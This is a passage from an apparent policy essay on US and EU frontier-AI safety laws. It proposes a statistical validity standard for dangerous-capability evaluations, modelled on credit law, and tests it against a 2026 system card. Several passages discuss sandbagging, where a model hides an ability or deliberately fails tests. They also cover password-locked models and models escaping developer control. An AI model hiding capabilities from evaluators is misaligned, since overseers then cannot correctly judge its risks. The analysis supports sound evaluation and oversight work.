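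Supporters of this approach can reasonably argue that evaluation methods change too quickly to be written into a statute, and that publication lets experts judge the evidence for themselves. But experts need exact counts to do that. Kaur found that developers rarely publish them, and a law that requires only "summaries" does not make developers do so.

New York's RAISE Act will impose duties very similar to California's from January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Unlike California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A framework that promised only "appropriate testing" may therefore be easier to challenge in New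 York.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million each | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

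In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois added a requirement for outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the state from 2027 but do not need a framework or an audit until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

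Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance" with the developer's duties to publish and follow a framework. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audit's purpose as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards".

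If a developer's framework promises ten attempts at each of 30 hacking tasks and the auditor finds all 300 in the logs, the auditor can report that the company complied. Those attempts might provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones, as in the earlier example, but the auditor has no duty to work that out. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, but the recommendations the Act calls for concern compliance rather than the quality of the evidence.

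The audit is still useful because the auditor sees unredacted documents and could discover that a developer skipped tests or misreported their results. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and keep the full version until five years after it retires the model.

The Illinois Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with people who have technical expertise in AI safety, and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It doesn't name any such standards for AI, and Illinois does not license auditors. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. An auditor that earned most of its income from one developer might still hesitate to criticise it, and the Act does not make clear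 whether that dependence counts as a financial interest.

### Federal proposals

Congress is considering federal rules that could replace some state laws. On October 16, 2026, Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. They would have to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

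According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. Registration tells the government who the evaluators are, but licensing can also require them to prove their competence first and lets the government remove those who do poor work.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, D.C., would make the decision.

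This arrangement would put the burden of proof on the government, the opposite of the test that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose. Suppose a model fails all 20 trials of a dangerous task. Twenty trials are too few to show that the model is safe, but the government could not use the failures to show that it is dangerous, so the model would stay on sale. The word "imminent" might make the government's case even harder to prove, because a court could decide that a model able to help with a biological weapon poses no imminent risk until somebody is about to use it that way.

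Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argues that Anthropic's draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic defended the proposals as "sensible policies" but conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

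One argument for a high bar is that it would make it harder for an administration to block a model on flimsy evidence or for political reasons. That is a good reason to involve a judge, but a weaker reason to let a developer benefit from an inconclusive test, because the developer controls the model and can usually run more trials.

### Voluntary standards

Technical standards cover evidence in more detail, but developers do not have to follow them. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued AI 800-2 on benchmark evaluations and AI 800-3 on statistical models for evaluations.

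Such documents could have a legal role under all three state laws, because a developer's framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "best practices" on which the industry agrees. The developer does not have to adopt any particular standard, but if its framework promises to follow one, it violates the law by failing to do so.

STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, would give readers much of what the state laws leave out. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and began with benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. STREAM asks developers to report:

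- the number of test items, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation methods
- how people performed on the same test, or why a human comparison was unsuitable
- which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability
- what evidence would prove the developer's conclusions wrong, and whether it specified this in advance
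- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them

If publishing a detail would help an attacker, the developer can give it to an independent body instead and publish a statement from that body.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of why small details matter. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 model, it changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but harder tests usually produce lower scores. A reader who compared o3's scores with human scores on the multiple-choice version could wrongly conclude that the model was far below human level.

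STREAM can also be used to score published reports, but it measures how well a developer reports its evaluations, not how good the evaluations are. A developer could run only 20 trials, describe them perfectly and earn full marks. Unlike readers of a vague report, though, readers of this one would know the number of trials and could calculate how weak the evidence is.

### Who could reject a weak evaluation

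In Europe, the Commission could reject an evaluation on statistical grounds. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to demand information, test a model itself and order a recall. It could tell a signatory to the Code that its sample was too small to meet the Code's requirement of "rigour", and the developer could challenge a resulting fine in the EU's courts. A developer that had not signed could dispute the meaning of "state of the art" in Article 55. In either case, judges would have to decide the minimum amount of evidence these general terms require, much as American judges would if a lender ever defended a scorecard under Regulation B.

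American attorneys general have a less direct route, through the ban in all three state laws on developers making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer ran only 20 trials and announced that they proved its model incapable of a certain attack, an attorney general could argue that the claim was misleading. But the laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, and the developer could point out that its competitors make similar claims on similar evidence. It could also avoid the problem by accurately saying only that the model failed all 20 attempts, so the ban encourages careful wording more than better tests.

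Attorneys general may also be able to bring a case against a developer for not following its own framework, but this can discourage developers from making precise promises. A company that promised 299 independent trials and ran 250 would have broken the law, while one that promised "appropriate testing" and ran 20 might not have, although its evidence would be much weaker. Private citizens cannot enforce these promises themselves, because New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under these provisions and California lets only its attorney general seek the penalties.

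New York may be best placed to do more. The RAISE Act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, and allows it to write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could probably make developers disclose their trial counts, error rates and elicitation methods. It is much more doubtful that it could reject an evaluation for being too small. Congress left the Federal Reserve to define "demonstrably and statistically sound," but the RAISE Act has no comparable standard for evaluations.

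## The credit standard rewritten for capability evaluations

A legislature could adapt Regulation B's definition to give New York's AI office, or a similar agency, a standard for evaluations. The draft wording below illustrates one way to do this and does not describe any bill. No published proposal appears to start from credit law's test of validity, although several borrow from finance in other ways.

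### Earlier borrowings from finance

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) draws on bank guidance on model risk, including independent validation and effective challenge, to judge complex models in safety-critical uses. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) applies the validation rules of the 2011 guidance to banks' use of generative AI, but not to the companies that build it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early warning system for frontier AI, in the hope that its indicators could guide policy, though imperfectly, as bank capital ratios do, without developers gaming them until they are useless.

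Other writers draw on the institutions that regulate finance. An article in Lawfare recommends supervised self-regulation, in which an industry body writes and enforces rules while a government agency oversees it, as with US stockbrokers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* discusses licensed private verifiers, an arrangement that the policy writer Dean Ball likens to bank supervision. These proposals would determine who checks the evidence but would not set a standard for how good it must be.

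*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the closest proposal on that question, a "Validity Case" for AI that draws conclusions about people, such as job applicants. An institution would have to state exactly what it claims, supply the evidence, list the changes that require new validation, and rely on the claim only as far as the evidence supports it. The paper derives this duty from an Indian Supreme Court ruling on privacy and does not discuss dangerous capabilities.

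### The exception

The statistically sound standard is an exception to ECOA's ban on age discrimination, so a rewritten standard also needs a general duty to make an exception from. The draft assumes a law that makes developers of the most capable models show adequate safeguards against certain listed harms before release. California, New York and Illinois mainly make developers publish and follow their own frameworks, so a legislature there would have to enact that duty too. The exception might read:

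> A developer need not show safeguards against a listed harm if a sound evaluation shows that its model can neither cause that harm nor materially help someone else cause it. An evaluation is sound only if it meets all four requirements.

### Comparison with known cases

Regulation B compares borrowers who repaid with borrowers who defaulted. Catastrophes cannot supply outcomes of that kind, so the draft substitutes subjects whose ability is already known:

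> 1. Within a reasonable preceding period, the developer ran the same procedure on models or people shown by independent evidence to have the capability, and on others shown by such evidence to lack it.

For a cybersecurity test, the developer might give the tasks to twenty novices and twenty professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems. If eighteen professionals and one novice succeed, the tasks separate the two groups well. If only ten professionals succeed, capable attackers fail the test half the time, so a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. The developer should also run the tasks on models, including a capable one such as GPT-6 Astra, which broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

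Researchers can also create their own known cases. Barnett and Thiergart cite work on "password-locked" models, which researchers train to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. An evaluator without the password tries to bring out the ability. If the evaluator fails, its methods would probably miss other hidden abilities.

The comparison cases need to be close to the danger threshold. Almost any test can distinguish GPT-2 from GPT-6 Astra, but a test that does so may still miss a model only slightly above the threshold. Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias, in which a diagnostic test looks more accurate than it is because its makers try it only on the very ill and the very healthy.

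The hardest problem is that there are too few capable models to test a procedure on. If a procedure detects the capability in all ten capable models tested, it could still miss as many as 26 percent of such models, at 95 percent confidence. To bring that limit below 5 percent, it would have to detect the capability in all of 59 independent models. Developers often build new models from old ones, so 59 releases might amount to only a handful of independent cases. Professional hackers could serve as test cases and are easier to find in such numbers, but a model can fail for reasons that don't affect people, such as a badly configured tool. A regulator would probably have to accept a looser limit on missed models at first and tighten it as comparison cases accumulate.

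### A test built for the stated threat

Regulation B requires a scoring system to serve the lender's legitimate business interests. That wording suits lenders because they bear their own bad debts, but other people would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model. The draft therefore ties the test to a threat:

> 2. The developer designed or chose the evaluation to measure the capability named in a stated threshold, for a stated kind of attacker with stated skills and resources.

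To satisfy this, the developer would connect each task to a step in an attack and explain why an attacker could not avoid that step.

A general measure of ability would not qualify. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 report in which the group tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that top its general capability index, met the standard it sets for employees. Since a high general score did not guarantee competence at a particular job, a model with a mediocre score could still be competent at a particular attack.

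For some dangers, developers have few existing tests to choose from. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none that covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A developer that wanted to rely on its model's inability in those areas would have to build its own tests.

An example from Mukundan and colleagues shows why the requirement matters even when a test works. An employer has a model that accurately predicts who will stay in a job for a year. Its managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence and reject the applicant. The employer is now claiming that the applicant will probably leave, that she lacks diligence, and that rejecting people like her improves recruitment. The model's accuracy supports only the first claim. An AI developer makes similar unsupported inferences when it concludes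 from a model's failure on fifty tasks that the model cannot help a particular attacker, and then that it needs no safeguards.

The hardest problem is an attack that nobody listed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, partly because a model's capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the systems around it. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. The draft cannot solve this problem and can only limit the exception to the threats a developer has tested for, so that the general duty to show safeguards still applies to unlisted attacks.

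### Error rates, fresh tasks and elicitation

The draft keeps Regulation B's reference to accepted statistical methods but, because the profession is younger in AI, adds three minimum conditions:

> 3. The developer has developed and validated the evaluation using accepted statistical principles and methodology. The developer has stated an upper limit on how often the evaluation misses the capability, used tasks that neither the model nor its trainers had access to, and recorded its elicitation methods in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat them.

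The upper limit would come from the known cases in requirement 1. A developer also needs a separate limit on the model's success rate, which comes from the number of independent trials.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version from flaws dated June to August 2026. Astra scored 39 percent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new tasks may also be harder, so the drop does not measure how much the model had memorised, but it shows that the original score was a poor predictor of performance on newer flaws.

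Memorised answers can wrongly support a developer's claim that its model lacks an ability, even though they raise scores. Suppose a capable comparison model passes because it has memorised the tasks. The procedure then appears to detect capable models reliably, but a new model with the same real ability and no memory of the tasks might fail and so qualify for the exception.

The hardest difficulty is telling inability from sandbagging. Mukundan and colleagues give a general reason why more test results of the same kind cannot settle such a question. Let o stand for the results and z for a hidden fact, here whether the model has the capability. An assumption about how the results relate to the hidden fact can be written as q(z | o), the probability of z given o. Combining it with the observed distribution of results, p(o), gives

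p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o).

Adding this up over the possible values of z always gives p(o), whatever q is, so every assumption fits the results equally well. If a model fails 1,000 trials, one analyst can assume that it lacks the ability and another that it is hiding the ability, and running another trial will not show which of them is right.

Evaluators need different evidence to rule out that a model is hiding an ability. They might train it further on similar tasks, rewarding success, and see whether its performance suddenly improves. They could test how often this method works by using it on the password-locked models, whose abilities researchers hid on purpose, although a model might hide an ability in some other way.

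### Revalidation and the pace of change

Regulation B's open-ended "periodic" revalidation is tolerable for scorecards, which usually lose accuracy over months or years. An AI rule needs definite triggers:

> 4. The developer repeats the validation at least once a year. It also does so before releasing a changed model, when materially better tools become available, and when the cost of an attempt falls to a quarter of its level at the last validation. It withdraws any claim that the new results do not support.

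A developer could satisfy this with a dated log of model changes, new tools and prices, and the test that followed each one. Some customers may soon want the same information. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* advises banks to ask AI vendors whether a major upgrade will lead to another federal assessment, and whether the version the government tested is the one on sale.

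Price belongs on the list because it determines how often an attacker can try. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack once in a thousand attempts and each attempt costs $10. An attacker with $1,000 can try 100 times and has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding. If the price falls 13-fold, the same money buys 1,300 attempts and the chance rises to about 73 percent. The model is no more capable and the original test result is still correct, but that result no longer supports the same conclusion about risk.

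At that pace, the cost would fall to a quarter in about six and a half months. A trigger set at half the starting cost would require revalidation roughly every three months, and one set at a tenth would require it about every eleven. Actual declines vary widely around the average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that a 75 percent score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop. Much of that saving came from using a newer model. The price of using one particular model may fall more slowly, so the trigger should follow the actual cost of an attempt rather than an industry average.

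Ability can also rise quickly from one model to the next. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 percent, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of the tier.

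A developer that had set a danger threshold of 50 percent on a test like this one might have felt safe at 38 percent, but its next model would have far exceeded the threshold. Mathematics is not a dangerous capability, though, and progress on an attack might be slower.

Requirement 4 works worst for models whose developers publish the weights, because nobody can recall the copies when a new test goes badly. Other people will also improve the tools used with these models without telling the developer. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, so an attacker could soon add a strong assistant at little cost. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore first show a margin large enough to cover the improvements it can foresee.

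### What a developer loses by failing

A lender whose scorecard fails Regulation B's definition may keep using it but loses the right to score age. The draft would treat AI developers the same way. Suppose a developer never ran its hacking tasks on a capable model, so its evaluation fails requirement 1. The developer may still release its model, but it cannot argue that the model is too weak at hacking to need safeguards. It has to show, for example, that it blocks requests for attacks, watches for suspicious accounts and protects the model against theft. The failed evaluation can still support the case for those protections, much as a judgmental system may still take some account of age.

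Barnett and Thiergart would let regulators halt development when a developer's justifications are inadequate. Regulators might hesitate to order a halt over a missing comparison model because the response is so drastic. An agency could routinely withdraw the exception as a penalty, and if it did so by mistake, the developer would have extra work but would not lose the whole product.

Mukundan and colleagues suggest a more graded scheme that would fit the draft. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too thin, the institution gathers more evidence or narrows the use. If the evidence supports only a limited use, the regulator permits only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, reliance on it is suspended and past decisions are reviewed. Under this scheme, a developer with good evidence that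 its model can't give amateurs dangerous help could rely on that inability for amateurs, while showing that it has safeguards against professionals.

A mild sanction works only if demonstrating safeguards is harder than validating the evaluation. If the agency accepted a one-page description of a content filter, developers would skip the validation, just as most lenders avoid the statistically sound standard by not scoring age. A legislature would also need a serious standard of evidence for safeguards, and credit law offers no model for one.

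The sanction is harsher than it looks for developers that publish weights. Anyone with a copy can remove most of the safeguards, so a developer that cannot rely on its model's lack of dangerous capabilities may have no other way to meet the general duty. Losing the exception could then amount to a ban on publication. Such a ban may be justified for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but the legislature should decide on it openly, because this effect is not apparent from the four requirements.

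### Validity and acceptable risk

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B* (1976) reproduces a distinction between validating a scoring system, which lenders had to do, and setting its cut-off, which they could do as they chose. The AI laws rarely separate the statistical question of whether a score measures risk from the value judgment of how much risk to accept.

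Suppose regulators in two countries accept the same evaluation as valid. It shows, with 95 percent confidence, that a model succeeds at a certain attack less than 0.8 percent of the time. If one country tolerates a rate of up to 1 percent and the other up to 0.5 percent, the developer qualifies for the exception only in the first.

The draft should depart from the 1976 proposal by having a public body, rather than the developer, set the threshold, because strangers bear much of the danger from an AI model. That body would also have to consider how many people might attempt the attack and how bad the result would be. The safety standards that Ziosi and colleagues follow define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and a capability evaluation alone measures neither.

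The two questions overlap somewhat, because choosing 95 percent confidence instead of 99 percent is a judgment about how often society can tolerate a mistake. Mukundan and colleagues similarly reject any universal accuracy threshold and let the seriousness of the consequences influence how strong the evidence must be. A workable division would have the public body set the tolerable success rate and the tolerable chance of wrongly clearing a model, while statisticians decide whether a test meets them.

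Under this division, a developer that thinks a threshold is too strict would have to argue openly for a different one, instead of choosing a test that is unlikely to detect the capability.

### Objections to the borrowing

Lenders had been building scorecards for about two decades when the Federal Reserve wrote its definition, so "accepted" methods already existed. AI evaluators have a much shorter history. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act has made evaluation a legal duty "without stabilizing its technical meaning", which leaves developers to define it. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, warn that AI companies also play a major role in designing the evaluations. If a law adopted whatever methods the industry accepts, developers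 could end up writing their own standard.

A law can help create the missing profession. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on AI safety, would turn independent verification into a field of its own, with auditors, evaluators and eventually insurers. The Council on Foreign Relations published a proposal for AI companies to fund shared testing equipment, while the work of defining "safe" and "tested" would be funded entirely from outside the industry. These are predictions and plans, and according to the same proposal, no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. But the objection is stronger for the parts of the draft on elicitation and threat scenarios, where experts still disagree, than for those on independent trials, error rates and held-out data, which are ordinary statistics.

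Critics could also object that numbers would create false confidence. *Measurement Without Validity* argues that evaluations of AI agents already overstate their validity and precision, and that a result is incomplete without evidence that graders agree and that simulations resemble reality. A claim that a procedure "misses at most 5 percent of capable models" could easily mislead a minister or a judge, because it covers only models like those in the comparison. The draft reduces this danger by requiring an evaluation to meet all four requirements, so that a precise error rate cannot make up for a badly chosen task. An agency could also require the developer to state, next to each figure, which attackers and conditions the figure does not cover. Without numbers, the uncertainty would remain, and a claim such as "unlikely" would be harder to challenge.

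Training to the test is a more serious problem. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that a model could win regulatory approval on a saturated or strategically designed set of tests while posing quite different risks. Someone outside the company therefore has to withhold some of the tasks from it, as Epoch AI does for FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for that benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If a company had trained on the problems it could see, its model should do better on those than on the withheld ones.

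Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the opposite. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those withheld from it. The difference was not statistically significant, and nobody has reason to suspect OpenAI of making its model fail at mathematics. In a dangerous-capability test, however, that pattern would be the suspicious one, because the developer benefits from low scores and might have trained the model to fail the tasks it had seen. The check is also weak with only 48 tasks, since even a 30-point gap could be chance.

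Bank regulators have long tried to spare small firms unnecessary cost. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, when the FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance on model risk, it did not expect banks with less than $1 billion in assets to follow it unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. The consultancy Charles River Associates similarly reads the 2026 threshold of $30 billion as a guide, so the guidance may still apply to a smaller bank with complex models. An AI rule could drop the size threshold and keep the criteria of significance, complexity and risk, because a small developer can build a dangerous model.

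Short tests and shared comparison cases would keep the cost down. Most small developers' models fall so far below the thresholds that a short test would show a wide margin. Developers could also share comparison cases, as lenders may pool their data under the official comments on Regulation B. A public institute could test a standard set of capable and incapable models once and publish the error rates. Each developer would then run the same procedure on its own model, and would still have to show that it had followed the procedure properly.

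Publishing the tasks could help attackers and spoil the tests. Yet *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that a court cannot meaningfully assess an algorithm's dependability until it knows the design, the data and the validation procedures. A developer could publish the number of trials, the comparison cases and the error limits, and give the tasks themselves only to the agency and to auditors with security clearance. The EU Court of Justice adopted a similar compromise for trade secrets in credit scoring. Developers would rarely need to disclose a model's inner workings because, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, seeing how a system computed an output does not establish what the output shows about the world.

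Judges make mistakes with statistics, as the reading of the Atlanta map in *Cherry* suggests, but they already have to screen scientific evidence. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, federal judges have asked whether anyone has tested an expert's method, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether they generally accept it. The draft would give judges more definite questions. An agency with its own statisticians should still make the first decision, because courts generally defer more to an agency's technical findings than to its reading of a statute.

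### Binding rule, guidance or safe harbour

The same four requirements would work differently depending on their legal form. For example, a developer might have run 400 clean, independent trials of a hacking task but never tried the task on a capable model.

Under a binding rule, the evaluation is unsound, and the agency can order the developer to show safeguards and ask a court to enforce the order. The main drawback is that binding rules take a long time to write. The Federal Reserve went through two drafts and more than a thousand comments to write its definition, and a rule that named particular AI tests could be out of date before it took effect. The draft here avoids this by naming kinds of evidence instead. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) similarly describes a regulation that would mention model evaluations and explain their purpose and general shape without prescribing every detail.

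Supervisory guidance is easier to revise. An examiner who noticed the missing comparison could ask for it and keep asking. Supervisors cannot enforce the 2026 bank guidance directly, but guidance still influences banks because examiners visit regularly and have other powers over them. No American agency has that relationship with AI developers, so guidance alone would probably have little effect on a company that wanted to release a model quickly.

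A self-regulatory body could supply the missing examiners. In a version of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark suggests a board of company representatives and independent directors, with the independent directors approved by a government agency. Industry would fund the body so that it can pay market salaries. He acknowledges the concern that the industry might capture the body. That risk is greatest if the body also decides which methods are accepted, so the agency should keep that decision.

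Under a safe harbour, a developer that met the standard would have a defence if someone later sued over harm the model caused. Developers that didn't meet it would face no penalty for that, but the one in the example would have to defend its test before a jury. The 1976 proposal took this approach to application forms. Lenders that used the Federal Reserve's model forms were sure of complying with the rules on what they could ask, while lenders that designed their own bore the risk of error.

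Only a legislature could make such a defence dependable. Hurwitz and Lu, in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions and found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive. A safe harbour also has less influence on the worst risks, because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed a company's total assets, and the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence beyond that point. If the standard proved too weak, the victims would bear the losses.

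Regulation B combines a binding definition, official comments that the agency can revise, and a defence for lenders that follow those comments in good faith. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, anyone may request an official interpretation, although the agency can decline to give one. An AI rule could copy this structure by putting the requirements in the binding text and the current sample sizes, comparison models and elicitation methods in the comments. A developer should lose the defence as soon as it learns that its model has the capability after all, even if the next scheduled validation is months away.

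## A published 2026 model assessment tested against the rewritten standard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The two share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The card is a suitable test of the draft standard because Anthropic bases its argument about one danger on the model's inability to cause it, and its arguments about others on safeguards.

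The biology results below come from that card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The cybersecurity example comes from the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, so its verdicts apply to 5.1 and may not hold for 5.2.

### What Anthropic claims the model cannot do

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, and Mowshowitz agrees.

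Anthropic therefore claims inability only for new weapons. For known weapons, it relies on Fable's biology safeguards. It makes no inability claim about cyberattacks either. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as "highly capable" in both fields and gives this as the reason for limiting access to vetted organisations.

Anthropic's confidence in its CB-2 judgments has varied. In June, it called its judgment on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it held the same judgment about Mythos 5.1, a more capable model, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic updated its threshold for new weapons between the two cards.

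A lender can approve more people by moving its cut-off, even if the applicants haven't changed. When a developer moves a threshold, it should apply both the old and new versions to its next model so that readers can tell whether the evidence or the definition changed.

### The biology exercise

To test for CB-2, Anthropic had teams work with Mythos 5.2 on two scientific problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths (metals used in electronics). Both problems appear to be harmless stand-ins for developing a new weapon. Graders scored the teams' reports.

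Each scenario had 16 participants. Thirteen in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model. If the teams had 16 hours, or two working days, Mythos 5.2 made them about seven and a half times as fast, and Opus 5.5 about four times as fast.

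No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of a small variation on existing work. It concluded that the model was very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis but poor at judging novelty and identifying which technical details mattered.

The time savings suggest a large and growing uplift, but the feasibility scores suggest that the model still cannot replace an expert. Anthropic's inability claim depends on giving more weight to the feasibility scores and the criticisms than to the time savings. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have met the threshold. He thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 has crossed the threshold, but he doubts that this method would catch a sudden advance beforehand.

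The quoted results include no control group. Participants and graders estimated what people could have done without the model, whereas the Boston laboratory trial measured it. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as Hong and colleagues' own forecasts for that trial were. In Anthropic's exercise, though, overestimating the time saved would make the model look more dangerous, which would not favour the company.

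The sample is also small. Thirteen out of 16 is 81 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 54 to 96 percent. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because teammates worked on the same project and may have influenced each other's answers.

The feasibility result has a similar problem. Even if 32 people had each written a separate report and none had scored above 3, the true share of such reports scoring above 3 could be as high as 9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 16 reports, the limit would be 17 percent. Since the participants worked in teams, 16 reports is the more realistic count.

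A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report. This slightly supports Anthropic's conclusion, because expertise should matter less if the model can replace it. But one top score could easily be luck.

Teams also reported significant problems with the product and its tools, which Anthropic said were not necessarily due to the model's capability. That explanation weakens a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability, because if faulty tools held the teams back, an attacker with better tools might do better.

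### The cybersecurity benchmark

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In its September summary, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on this and three other tests. The summary ranks the models without giving scores, numbers of attempts or margins of error.

Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1's greater cyber capabilities warranted a wider safety margin, so its safeguards would continue to block some harmless requests. As with the protections for Opus 4, this decision needs less precise evidence than a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability would.

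The summary does not describe the tools or prompting used in the test. The card also says in one place that the version of Mythos 5.1 Anthropic used to measure capabilities had "more permissive safeguards" and in another that it had none. A model that refuses some tasks will score below its real ability, so an evaluator trying to repeat the test would need to know which description is right.

ExploitBench does have one known capable case for comparison, Mythos Preview. Anthropic first assessed that model by asking it to find unknown flaws and build attacks on them, because no public benchmark was hard enough. Anthropic therefore already had outside evidence of the model's ability when it later ran the model on ExploitBench.

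### Verdicts on the four requirements

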